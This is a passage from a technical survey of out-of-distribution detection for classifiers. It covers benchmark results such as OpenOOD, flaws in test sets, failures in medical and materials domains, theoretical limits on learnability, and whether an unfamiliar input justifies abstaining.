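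WOODS, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues proposed in 2022, collects this information during use. It trains the network on the unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the deployed system has received. The network learns to reject as many of these inputs as possible while still accepting most known familiar examples and classifying them accurately. Because the familiar inputs in the mixture resemble those examples, the network can reject mainly the unfamiliar ones. In Shah's tests, WOODS had AUROCs of 0.777 for cars and 0.762 for flowers, better than ordinary training but worse than outlier exposure. Shah built the mixture from leaves and the same 1,600 photographs, not from real deployment data. In practice, the system has no detector trained to reject unfamiliar inputs until it has received some, and later ones must resemble those for the method to work.

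## How good are the detectors when all are tested the same way?

On ImageNet, the best post-hoc detectors are much better than the maximum softmax probability (MSP) at detecting far-OOD images, but only slightly better at detecting near-OOD images. The ranking of detectors changes from one dataset to another, and many detectors reject blurred or restyled pictures of classes the network was trained on.

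### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

Zhang and colleagues compared the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. Their benchmark, OpenOOD v1.5, tests about 40 methods under the same rules, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K as reference distributions.

The benchmark uses separate images for tuning and testing. For ImageNet-1K, the tuning set has 5,000 familiar images and 1,763 unfamiliar ones from the OpenImage-O collection. If a post-hoc detector has an adjustable setting, such as the ceiling in ReAct, the benchmark uses the value that gives the highest AUROC on these images. The test uses 45,000 other familiar images, and its unfamiliar classes do not overlap with those in the tuning set.

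The near-OOD group for ImageNet-1K consists of SSB-Hard, with 49,000 images from 980 classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 images. The far-OOD group consists of species photographs from iNaturalist, surface textures, and the rest of OpenImage-O. The table shows the average AUROC for each group. The ImageNet-1K results come from one ready-made ResNet-50, and the CIFAR-10 results are averages over three ResNet-18s.

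| Detector | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.760 | 0.852 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| Energy score | 0.759 | 0.895 | 0.876 | 0.912 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.554 | 0.743 | 0.842 | 0.897 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.711 | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.930 |
| ASH | 0.782 | 0.957 | 0.753 | 0.785 |

Given a familiar image and a far-OOD image on ImageNet, the MSP ranks the far-OOD image as more familiar about 15% of the time, and ASH does so about 4% of the time. With near-OOD images, the error rates are much closer, at 24% for the MSP and 22% for ASH. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the improvement is smaller on near-OOD images because earlier researchers mainly used far-OOD datasets to design and test their methods. Grouping the ImageNet datasets by difficulty probably also contributes to this difference.

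ASH is the best of these five detectors on ImageNet-1K and the worst on CIFAR-10. No method in the full comparison was best on every benchmark. The averages also hide differences between datasets in the same group. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) reports ResNet-50 results for individual far-OOD datasets. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.898 on textures, compared with 0.824 for the MSP, but 0.637 on iNaturalist, compared with 0.884 for the MSP.

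### How far the results carry over

The scores are reproducible. *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* (2026) reran six of the detectors on the same ResNet-50 with new code. On near-OOD images, four scored within 0.02 percentage points of their published AUROC. The far-OOD results were up to 1.3 points lower, apparently because the test sets differed slightly.

Changing the network has a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues also tested two vision transformers with an accuracy of about 81%, compared with 76% for the ResNet-50, and found no clear improvement in detection. ASH and ReAct performed much worse on the transformers. Higher accuracy doesn't necessarily improve detection, as Krumpl and colleagues also found when comparing training procedures. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025) report in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* that the newer networks in a widely used software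 library are more accurate than the older ones but much worse at OOD detection.

Better features can help with near-OOD images too. DINOv2, a network trained on a large collection of unlabeled images, beat an ordinary ImageNet classifier of the same design in all of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons. The best near-OOD AUROC among the ResNet-50 results was 0.822, achieved by combining ASH with AugMix, which trains the network on blends of each picture with altered copies of it.

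OpenOOD's public leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has posted no news since June 2023, but newer papers report results on the same datasets. The detector in *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses CLIP, a network that learned to match images with captions. It reached an AUROC of 0.967 on textures (far-OOD) and 0.842 on NINCO (near-OOD), so the gap between far-OOD and near-OOD remains.

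### Accepting altered pictures of known classes

In the standard test, the familiar images are ordinary photographs like those in training, so a detector can score well by rejecting anything that looks unusual. *Full-spectrum* testing adds altered pictures of the known classes to the familiar group and leaves the unfamiliar group unchanged. The detector must then accept a blurred picture of a dog but still reject a new kind of animal.

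For ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues added 10,000 images with blur, noise and other corruptions. They also added all of ImageNet-R, which shows known objects in other styles, and all of ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs of the same classes. The near-OOD AUROC of most detectors fell by more than 0.10. The MSP's near-OOD AUROC fell from 0.760 to 0.608, and its far-OOD AUROC from 0.852 to 0.723. MOS, which sorts classes into broader groups, had the smallest near-OOD drop, from 0.729 to 0.662.

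These figures average over ordinary and altered pictures, so they understate how badly the MSP does on the altered ones. There are 45,000 ordinary pictures and 50,000 altered ones, including 30,000 from ImageNet-R and 10,000 from ImageNet-V2. If the AUROC is 0.760 for the ordinary pictures and 0.608 overall, it must be about 0.47 for the altered ones. The MSP therefore ranks an altered picture of a known object as more anomalous than a near-OOD picture of a new object slightly more than half the time.

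The classifier's accuracy fell from 76.2% on the ordinary pictures to 54.4% on the mixture. By the same calculation, it labels only about 35% of the altered pictures correctly. Low confidence is therefore justified for most of the altered pictures, but the full-spectrum test counts every rejection of one as an error. Zhang and colleagues defend this rule by arguing that a person would not call a blurred dog something new, and that rejecting it wastes the classifier's ability to cope with such changes.

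AugMix helped here too, raising the near-OOD AUROC from 0.612 to 0.697 when combined with SHE, a detector that compares an input's features with a stored template for each class.

### Faults in the test sets

Some popular "unfamiliar" datasets contain familiar objects. NINCO and ImageNet-OOD are meant to avoid this problem, and NINCO's images were checked by hand. The NINCO project also sampled 400 images from each of eleven existing datasets and removed every image with an ImageNet-1K object in it. For ImageNet-O, 309 images remained, so about 23% of the sample had contained a familiar object. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) uses these samples to measure the effect of the familiar objects.

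If a detector treated such images like any other familiar ones, it would get half of the pairs involving them right by chance. Even if it made no other mistakes, its AUROC would be only 0.77 × 1 + 0.23 × 0.5 ≈ 0.89. But with a strong vision transformer, the best detector reached 0.958 on the full dataset, so it must have given high anomaly scores to many images despite the familiar objects in them. Those rejections counted as successes, though some may have been wrong. On the cleaned sample, the best AUROC was 0.968 and the best FPR95 fell from 18.0% to 12.3%, so the hidden familiar objects made the measured performance slightly worse in this case.

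*Fi-ImageNet-1k* also introduces a test set of 655 unfamiliar images found in ImageNet's validation set. They come from the same source as the familiar images, so a detector gets little help from differences in how the two datasets were collected. With the same transformer, the best of 21 detectors had an AUROC of 0.842 and an FPR95 of 65.0%.

Resizing images can make a test too easy. Shrinking a photograph without smoothing it first leaves jagged edges, and a detector can respond to those edges instead of the unfamiliar object. Zhang and colleagues exclude two resized datasets from the ODIN paper because resizing artefacts make detection trivial. They also exclude ImageNet-O because its creators selected images that fool a ResNet-50 with the MSP, which puts that combination at a disadvantage.

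A third fault is tuning a detector on the same outliers used to test it, as Liang and colleagues did for ODIN. When tuned on separate images, ODIN had an AUROC on CIFAR-10 of 0.829 for near-OOD images and 0.880 for far-OOD images, both lower than the MSP's. The networks and test sets also differed from those in the original paper, so tuning may explain only part of why ODIN no longer beat the MSP.

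### The Invisible Gorilla Effect

*The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Anthony, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested 40 detectors on seven benchmarks from medicine and industrial inspection. The researchers trained one network to tell malignant skin lesions from benign ones using photographs without ink marks, then gave it photographs with ink on the skin. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 31.5% higher for red ink, which resembles the lesions, than for black ink.

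Detectors tend to miss subtle unfamiliar objects that look unlike the part of the image the network uses for its task, a tendency called the Invisible Gorilla Effect. The name comes from an experiment in which people counting basketball passes between players in white shirts often failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit. On the skin photographs, the AUROC for marks with dissimilar colours averaged 7.1 percentage points lower for detectors based on hidden features and 1.5 points lower for detectors based mainly on the network's output.

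Two experiments suggest that the colour itself matters. The researchers digitally recoloured the colour charts that appear in some skin photographs, and most detectors still did better on charts that resembled the lesions. They also trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays, where the heart looks bright. The Mahalanobis detector found small bright squares more easily than dark ones. When the researchers darkened the hearts in the training images, it found dark squares more easily.

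This is probably because differences in colour mostly change the features in directions that already vary widely among familiar images, and the Mahalanobis distance gives those directions little weight. Removing five colour-sensitive directions from the features narrowed the gap for several detectors, but varying the colours during training had inconsistent effects.

The overlooked marks lowered the classifier's accuracy, by 9 percentage points for black ink and 20 for purple ink. Anthony and colleagues report each detector at its best setting, so the AUROCs are probably optimistic.

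### Rankings that reverse on tissue images

*SABRE* (Wisell and Sekeh, 2026) used the same CLIP network for everyday photographs and microscope images of colorectal tissue. The table shows the AUROC for detecting iNaturalist photographs when 100 ImageNet classes are the familiar data, and for detecting tissue types held out from the familiar group.

| Detector | iNaturalist | Held-out tissue |
|---|---|---|
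| MSP | 0.879 | 0.299 |
| Energy score | 0.985 | 0.436 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.931 | 0.796 |

On tissue, the energy score tends to rank familiar images as more anomalous than unfamiliar ones, even though it would be the natural choice after the first test. SABRE uses language models to choose among nine detectors and weights each by its AUROC on a small labelled sample from the new domain. It reached 0.763 on the tissue test, but choosing detectors at random with the same weights reached 0.766, so the improvement came from the labelled sample, not the language models' choices. The sample has to include unfamiliar images, which an operator may not have before deployment.

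### Materials instead of pictures

*MOOD* (Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) tested detectors on networks that predict physical properties of materials, such as stiffness or refractive index, from their atomic structure. Each test held out a group of materials, for example all carbides, as the unfamiliar data. The study combined five prediction tasks, four network designs and 15 ways of splitting the materials, then dropped settings with too few unfamiliar materials, leaving 264.

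All 15 unsupervised detectors had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance, including nearest neighbours and versions of the Mahalanobis detector and ViM. The best one, which measures the angle between an input's features and those of the nearest training example, averaged 0.531 and exceeded 0.55 in only 13.5% of settings. The study covers only detectors that use the final features, so it does not show how ensembles or other measures of the network's uncertainty would perform.

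Yu and colleagues trained simple classifiers on labelled examples of both groups to test whether the features contained any sign of the shift. For refractive index and shear stiffness, these classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.60, so the features contained some information that the detectors mostly missed. For the other three tasks, the average was about 0.50, even when the two groups differed substantially in chemical composition. The networks had apparently discarded the difference, as in feature collapse.

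Some of these materials may not have needed a warning. In 111 of the 264 settings, the network's average error was no higher on the unfamiliar group than on the familiar one. In the other 153, the best detector's AUROC tended to be higher when the error increased more, and the size of this increase accounted for 45% of the variation in AUROC. Abstaining on the materials with the highest anomaly scores removed more large errors than abstaining at random, but the detectors achieved 14% to 37% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the errors.

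## Do these detectors answer the wrong question?

Detectors built on a classifier score how uncertain its prediction is or how unusual its features are. Li and colleagues argue that neither score shows whether an input came from a different distribution, and that adjusting the scores cannot fix this. Their experiments support much of this criticism. But learning theory shows that no method can detect every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar examples alone, so changing the type of detector would not fully solve the problem.

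### Uncertainty about the label

A score based on logits or probabilities measures how hard it is to choose among the known labels. That choice can be hard even for a familiar input. For example, a photograph of a computer on a desk can fit two ImageNet classes equally well.

Li and colleagues used human annotations to find ImageNet photographs with several valid labels. Across several networks, logit-based scores indicated more uncertainty on average for these photographs than for other familiar ones. The researchers then tested how well the scores separated these photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from classes outside ImageNet-1K. The AUROC was only around 0.6, so the familiar photograph scored as more anomalous than the unfamiliar one in about 40% of pairs.

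A classifier can also confidently assign a label to an unfamiliar input. When Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, it classified dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks. On ImageNet classifiers, all the logit-based detectors performed close to chance on photographs of striped textures, perhaps because stripes are strong evidence for known classes such as zebras and tigers. These cases show that the error can be severe, but not how common it is, because the researchers selected them as illustrations.

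A broader test covered 14 ImageNet networks and three unfamiliar datasets. The average FPR95 was 66.5% for the maximum softmax probability (MSP) and above 60% for the maximum logit, the energy score and the entropy of the class probabilities. Results differed widely between datasets. On texture photographs alone, the average across the 14 networks was about 60% for the MSP and 49% for the maximum logit.

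### Missing features and irrelevant ones

A distance-based detector can fail because of feature collapse, as it did when the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was tested on dogs (AUROC 0.537). It can also fail when the features distinguish familiar from unfamiliar inputs but the distance gives that difference too little weight.

To separate these causes, Li and colleagues took features from four ImageNet networks and trained a linear classifier on labelled familiar and unfamiliar images. They call this classifier an *oracle* because a real detector would not have the unfamiliar images. They treat its remaining error on new images, 1 − AUROC, as the error due to missing features.

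They also ran the Mahalanobis detector on only the directions in which the familiar and unfamiliar features together varied most, keeping the top 32, 64, 128 or 256, whichever gave the highest AUROC. If the AUROC is 0.72 with all the features, 0.84 with the best directions and 0.88 for the oracle, the total error of 0.28 consists of 0.12 from irrelevant features, 0.12 from missing features and 0.04 from other causes.

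In the experiment, selecting the best directions improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between the Mahalanobis detector and the oracle. However, the best directions varied with the unfamiliar dataset. For one transformer, the top 32 directions computed from ImageNet and ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but made detection of textures and iNaturalist much worse.

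The relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to correct for irrelevant directions using only familiar data. On the vision transformers, they improved little on the plain distance and sometimes did worse. Adding the normalised Mahalanobis and MSP scores together helped some networks detect textures but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD.

Uneven training data can make a familiar class look atypical too. *Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) examined networks trained on CIFAR data in which some classes were much rarer than others. The feature vectors of the rare classes were about 1.13 to 1.49 times as long as those of the common ones. A plain Mahalanobis detector can therefore flag inputs as unfamiliar because their class was rare in the training data.

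### Larger networks and broader training

Larger networks and more varied training data reduce these errors. Li and colleagues compared 14 networks and found that the maximum logit's FPR95 on ImageNet-OOD was 84.6% with ResNet-18 and 44.8% with the largest DINOv2 network. They acknowledge that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection, because the network learns more features that might distinguish a new class.

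But the improvement was slow for near-OOD images. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle's error was still above 5% for the largest DINOv2 network. Across 12 networks, the best of six ordinary detectors always did worse than the oracle. Selecting the best feature directions removed much of this difference.

Li and colleagues also compared the MSP's AUROC with classification accuracy for 54 networks. Detection generally improved with accuracy, but above about 75% accuracy it depended more on the pretraining data. It was especially good for networks pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which supplied the ImageNet-OOD images. These networks had already learned from the supposedly new classes, even though their final layer had no labels for them. Broad pretraining can therefore improve a test result by making the test classes more familiar.

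### What familiar examples can reveal

Detection can be impossible even when no classifier limits it. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues studied procedures that receive only familiar examples and produce a rule for labelling or rejecting new inputs. They call detection *learnable* for a set of situations if some procedure's expected error approaches the lowest achievable error as the number of examples grows. Each situation consists of a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar one and the proportion of each among new inputs. The same procedure must work in every situation, with a single guarantee on how fast its error falls.

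Let α be the proportion of unfamiliar inputs. If a rule *h* makes errors on a share R_in of familiar inputs and a share R_out of unfamiliar ones, its total error is

R_α(*h*) = (1 − α) R_in(*h*) + α R_out(*h*).

Suppose that 20% of familiar inputs and 50% of unfamiliar ones fall in a region where the two distributions overlap, and that a detector makes errors only there. If a fraction α of all inputs is unfamiliar, accepting every input in the region gives an error rate of 0.5α, and rejecting every input there gives 0.2(1 − α). Accepting is better when 10% of inputs are unfamiliar (5% error versus 18%), but rejecting is better when half are (10% versus 25%). The training examples are the same in both cases, so a detector cannot learn from them which rule to use.

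Fang and colleagues express this as a necessary condition. For every α, the lowest achievable total error must equal

(1 − α) × (lowest R_in) + α × (lowest R_out).

In other words, the procedure must approach the lowest error on both groups at once. In the example, accepting everything reduces R_in to 0 and rejecting everything reduces R_out to 0, but no rule does both, so the condition fails. Fang and colleagues prove that detection is therefore not learnable if the situations can include any pair of distributions, except in trivial cases where the available rules all reject the same inputs.

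Removing the overlap does not solve the problem. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for rules of limited flexibility, such as those a fixed-size network can usually represent. This result applies if the rules can reject any given input and can accept an unlimited number of inputs. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends both results to the AUROC, which does not depend on α.

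Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that allowing arbitrarily flexible rules does not help either. They also disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues about when detection is learnable. In their counterexample, each rule accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. If the excluded number never appears in training, a detector cannot distinguish it from other numbers that did not appear. They also prove that if the familiar and unfamiliar distributions are assumed only to be disjoint, no procedure can guarantee an expected error below α(1 − α), where α is the share of unfamiliar inputs. This bound is 25% when half of the inputs are unfamiliar.

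Detection becomes learnable with stronger assumptions, as the table shows.

| Assumption | Is detection learnable? |
|---|---|
| Any two distributions are possible | No |
| The distributions do not overlap | Not in general |
| They do not overlap, and there are finitely many possible inputs | Yes, with a large enough network |
| They are separated by more than a known distance | Yes |
| They do not overlap, and one has a density whose smoothness is known | Yes |

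For the last two rows, Garov and Chaudhuri allow the number of examples needed to depend on the familiar distribution. Setting a single limit on that number for all situations requires a known bound on how far apart familiar inputs can be.

If every unfamiliar input is more than a distance τ from every familiar one, a detector that accepts only inputs within τ of a training example will never accept an unfamiliar input. With enough examples, it will also accept nearly all familiar ones. This rule is close to the nearest-neighbour detector, which Fang and colleagues say has a similar guarantee for far-OOD inputs. A smooth density helps because it cannot rise suddenly at the boundary between the two groups, which limits how much of the smoothly distributed group can lie near the other.

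These guarantees can require an impractical amount of data. Suppose the familiar inputs fill a cube with sides of length 1 and each example covers a smaller cube with sides of length 0.1. Covering the large cube takes 1,000 examples in three dimensions and 10 billion in ten. The assumption of finitely many inputs holds for digital images, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of the size used in CIFAR-10.

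If a detector uses features, the assumptions must also hold for those features. Feature collapse can make two distributions overlap in feature space even if they were separate as images, so ordinary training can make a problem unlearnable when it was learnable in principle.

Fang and colleagues conclude that researchers should not expect one algorithm to work everywhere. If there are finitely many familiar distributions and the inputs are bounded, detection is learnable if and only if each familiar distribution has one rule that is nearly optimal for it and for every unfamiliar distribution that might accompany it. Narrowing down the possible unfamiliar inputs makes this condition easier to meet.

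### How well the criticism holds up

A feature-based method can sometimes reduce the oracle's error, although Li and colleagues claim that none can, because a linear classifier can miss a difference that a distance detects easily. Suppose familiar inputs have values near 0 on a single feature, while half of the unfamiliar inputs are near −3 and half near 3. A linear score can only rank inputs by increasing or decreasing value, so its AUROC is about 0.5. Distance from 0 separates the groups perfectly.

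The oracle can also be too optimistic. It may learn differences in how two datasets were collected, and those differences may not exist between the familiar and unfamiliar inputs of a real system. Its error is better treated as an estimate of how well a linear classifier can separate two particular datasets. It is still informative that none of the six ordinary detectors beat it, even though several use nonlinear scores.

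Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 tests on images, documents and text. A linear classifier given labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar data had AUROCs between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector trained only on familiar data closed the gap. For posts about Mac hardware, a newsgroup subject left out of the detectors' training data, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.88 and the detectors had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.60.

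But some apparent failures came from a mistake in the test. One document benchmark treated memos as unfamiliar, although the network had trained on memos and the detector's familiar examples included them. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the network, one detector's AUROC rose from 0.326 to 0.911. This kind of mistake cannot explain the result for dogs, because that network had trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. Balachandran also checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. Only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 showed the warning signs, which he attributes to genuine difficulty.

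Unusual features can be a very good sign that an input is unfamiliar when it differs greatly from the training data, but they can miss new classes from the same subject area. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) applied the Mahalanobis detector to features from a small DINOv2 network on eight specialised image collections. The average FPR95 was 1.1% for images from outside a collection's subject area and 81.2% for held-out classes from within it. With images of colon tissue, the detector accepted 0.35% of the outside images but every image of a held-out tissue type.

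The title of Li and colleagues' 2025 conference version refers only to supervised classifiers, which learn from labelled examples. DINOv2 learned its features without labels, so the failure on held-out classes suggests the problem is broader. Either the general-purpose features also fail to capture the relevant differences, or the distance gives those differences too little weight.

Logit-based detectors do confuse inputs that are hard to label with unfamiliar ones, but only partly. Krumpl and colleagues tested whether detectors could distinguish unfamiliar images from familiar ones that the classifier had mislabelled. The detectors performed much worse on this test than when the familiar images were correctly labelled, especially detectors whose scores are closely tied to confidence, such as the MSP. But they could still separate the groups to some extent, so Krumpl and colleagues conclude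 that they do more than find classification errors.

*OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) responds more directly. It tested detectors on recordings of the brain's electrical activity, and only generative methods flagged the unfamiliar recordings that caused the model to fail. The paper presents this result as support for Li and colleagues. The result supports their criticism of classifier-based detectors but counts against their similarly negative view of generative models. Combining the two kinds of detector protected against more types of failure than using either alone.

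Li and colleagues recommend estimating the probability that an input came from a different distribution. Zhang and Wischik similarly argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that a ratio of two likelihoods is a principled score. But the ratio depends on a guess about how unfamiliar inputs will differ from familiar ones, which can't be learned from familiar examples alone. The background models and compressors used to correct likelihoods depend on the same kind of guess.

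## Is being unfamiliar a good reason to abstain?

Unfamiliarity is a good reason to abstain if it makes a wrong answer more likely, or if a wrong answer to an unfamiliar input would be especially harmful. But models answer many unfamiliar inputs correctly and make mistakes on familiar ones. Abstaining only on unfamiliar inputs therefore withholds some right answers and lets some wrong ones through.

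### Two goals and four cases

*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes OOD detection from error detection. An OOD detector should reject inputs from outside the reference distribution, whereas an error detector should reject inputs that the model gets wrong. The paper calls the inputs that a model gets right its *scope*. Two classifiers with the same training data can have different scopes, in which case their ideal error detectors differ even though they share the same ideal OOD detector.

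The table gives an example of each case for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar input | An ordinary photograph of a cat, labelled "cat" | An ordinary photograph of a frog, labelled as another class |
| Unfamiliar input | A photograph of a cat made far too bright, still labelled "cat" | A dinosaur, which has no correct class on the list |

An OOD detector and an error detector should both accept the ordinary cat and reject the dinosaur. The OOD detector should also reject the bright cat, which is unfamiliar but correctly classified, and accept the frog, which is familiar but misclassified. The error detector should accept the bright cat and reject the frog. If all the unfamiliar inputs belong to new classes, every available label is wrong for them, so no case like the bright cat can occur, though familiar errors like the frog still do.

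Guérin and colleagues use brightness to show that it is hard to say where OOD begins. Their classifier was right on 93.7% of the original pictures and on 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at three increasing levels of brightness. None of these levels is an obvious boundary, though it is usually clear whether a label is right. Full-spectrum testing avoids having to set a boundary by treating every altered picture of a known class as one to accept, even if the classifier mislabels it. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns landing aircraft by camera, defines a model's scope more loosely, as the inputs on which the model is acceptably accurate.

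A detector has to estimate the chance of an error because the right answer isn't available when it runs. Unfamiliarity can be evidence for that estimate. For example, if the only information a system has is that a picture is at the highest brightness level, the chance of a right answer is about 38%, and abstaining is reasonable even if the label "cat" is correct.

Some criticisms of detectors also matter more for one goal than for another. Li and colleagues count it as a failure when a detector gives a familiar photograph that fits two classes a higher anomaly score than an unfamiliar one. For an error detector, a high score on the ambiguous photograph can be correct, because the classifier may well choose the wrong label.

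### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues tested how well a perfect OOD detector would catch errors. They could simulate one because they knew which test images were unfamiliar. The tests covered two networks and 27 unfamiliar datasets, which included new classes, altered images such as blurred ones, and images an attacker had modified to fool the network.

In more than half of the 18 tests with new classes, the perfect detector missed over 7% of the classifier's errors, all of them on familiar images. It missed a larger share in the tests with altered or attacked images, where it also rejected many correct answers.

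The share of errors an OOD detector catches depends on how many inputs are unfamiliar. Suppose a classifier mislabels 6% of familiar pictures. In a test with 10,000 familiar pictures and 10,000 from new classes, it mislabels 600 of the familiar pictures and all 10,000 of the new ones, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 100 of 10,000 pictures are from new classes, the classifier makes 594 errors on familiar pictures and 100 on new ones, and the same detector catches only 14% of the errors. A test with equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs can therefore greatly overstate how much an OOD detector would reduce errors in practice.

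Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that their ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch errors or unfamiliar inputs. Outside-the-Box, which accepts an input if its features fall within the ranges found in training, caught the largest share of errors but not the largest share of unfamiliar inputs. ReAct's advantage was clearer for errors than for unfamiliar inputs. For detectors with an adjustable threshold, the researchers used the best threshold for each test, which an operator would not know in advance.

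Whether the goal is to detect errors or OOD inputs can also change how engineers should build a detector. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A single misclassified example with unusual features can widen the ranges that Outside-the-Box accepts. When Guérin and colleagues left misclassified examples out, the detector caught 77% of errors on average instead of 75%, and about 68% of its rejections were still errors. Leaving them out would make less sense for OOD detection, because they come from the reference distribution. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, also adopts error detection as its goal and notes that training data often contain misclassified examples.

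### Measuring the errors that get through

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) compared methods from OOD detection, error detection and related fields by how well they prevent wrong answers. It used the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), which is the error rate among the inputs a system answers, averaged over every possible threshold, so lower is better.

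Suppose a classifier labels four pictures and gets one wrong. If it is least confident about that picture, the error rate is 0 when the system answers for only the one, two or three pictures the classifier is most confident about, and 1/4 when it answers for all four. The AURC is the average of these four rates, about 0.06. If the classifier is most confident about the picture it got wrong, the error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, and the AURC is about 0.52.

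The AURC also reflects the classifier's accuracy, which matters because some methods change how the classifier trains. A method could raise its AUROC for detecting errors by making the classifier commit more errors that are easy to detect. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the correct class, had a higher AUROC than a softmax baseline that averages many predictions, each made with random parts of the network switched off. But the baseline's classifier was more accurate, and its AURC was better, at 0.067 compared with 0.073.

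The table shows some of the AURCs for a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data.

| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| New kinds of object within known broad classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Blur, noise and other corruptions | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| New classes from Tiny ImageNet | 0.255 | 0.222 |
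| House numbers | 0.456 | 0.470 |

The Mahalanobis detector was better on two of the three sets of new classes, but the maximum softmax probability (MSP) was better in every other comparison. The AURC values for new classes are high partly because every answer there is wrong, so even perfect ranking would give an AURC of about 0.15 if half of the inputs came from new classes. Jaeger and colleagues also removed the misclassified familiar images from these tests, so the last three rows do not show how well a detector handles both kinds of error together.

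No method from the literature consistently beat the softmax baselines across all the study's datasets. Methods designed for OOD detection did best mainly on new classes very different from the familiar ones. This is strong evidence against choosing a detector by its OOD results alone, but the study included few OOD detectors and left out nearest neighbours and ViM, for example.

Jaeger and colleagues found that rounding error can also make the MSP look worse than it is. The standard 32-bit format rounds probabilities very close to 1 to exactly 1, so they lose their order. With the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, the MSP's AUROC for detecting errors was 0.859 in 32-bit format and 0.949 in 64-bit format. Researchers who use the standard format may therefore exaggerate a new detector's advantage over the MSP.

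### Separating right and wrong familiar answers

Krumpl and colleagues split the familiar images into those the classifier labelled correctly and those it mislabelled. The table gives AUROCs averaged over 56 ResNet-50 models and four categories of unfamiliar images.

| Detector | Right from wrong familiar answers | Right familiar answers from OOD | Wrong familiar answers from OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
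| MSP | 0.848 | 0.907 | 0.677 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.632 | 0.891 | 0.840 |
| GRAM | 0.500 | 0.897 | 0.897 |

GRAM separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones equally well whether or not the classifier got the familiar ones right. Krumpl and colleagues consider this a strength, because GRAM's scores respond to the change in distribution rather than to the classifier's mistakes. But GRAM is no better than chance at detecting errors on familiar images. The MSP often fails to separate those errors from unfamiliar images, which doesn't matter if the system should abstain on both.

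Suppose half of the inputs a system should reject are familiar ones it gets wrong and half are unfamiliar. The AUROC for separating correct answers from these inputs is the average of the first two columns, which is 0.88 for the MSP, 0.76 for nearest neighbours and 0.70 for GRAM. When the system has to reject only unfamiliar images, the three detectors' AUROCs differ by less than 0.02.

### A rule for both kinds of mistake

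Chow's rule abstains when the expected penalty for a wrong answer exceeds the penalty for abstaining. Narasimhan and colleagues extended this rule in 2023 to a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Their version abstains if

(1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − p_max(x)) + c_out · p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID) > c_in.

Here p_max(x) is the true probability of the most likely class for a familiar input x, so 1 − p_max(x) is the chance that predicting that class is wrong. The weight c_in is the penalty for rejecting a familiar input, and c_out is the penalty for accepting an unfamiliar one. The remaining weight, 1 − c_in − c_out, is the penalty for a wrong answer to a familiar input.

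The rule comes from comparing the expected penalties for answering and abstaining at x. The penalty for answering is (1 − c_in − c_out)(1 − p_max(x)) p(x | ID) for familiar inputs, plus c_out · p(x | OOD) for unfamiliar ones. The penalty for abstaining is c_in · p(x | ID). Dividing all the terms by p(x | ID) gives the formula.

Suppose c_in is 0.1 and c_out is 0.3, which leaves a weight of 0.6 for errors on familiar inputs.

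| Chance of error | Ratio of densities | Left side of the rule | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.030 + 0.015 = 0.045 | Answer |
| 30% | 0.05 | 0.180 + 0.015 = 0.195 | Abstain |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.030 + 0.150 = 0.180 | Abstain |
| 12% | 0.15 | 0.072 + 0.045 = 0.117 | Abstain |

In the last row, neither term exceeds 0.1, but their sum does. Separate detectors for errors and for unfamiliar inputs would both accept this input if each compared its own term with 0.1.

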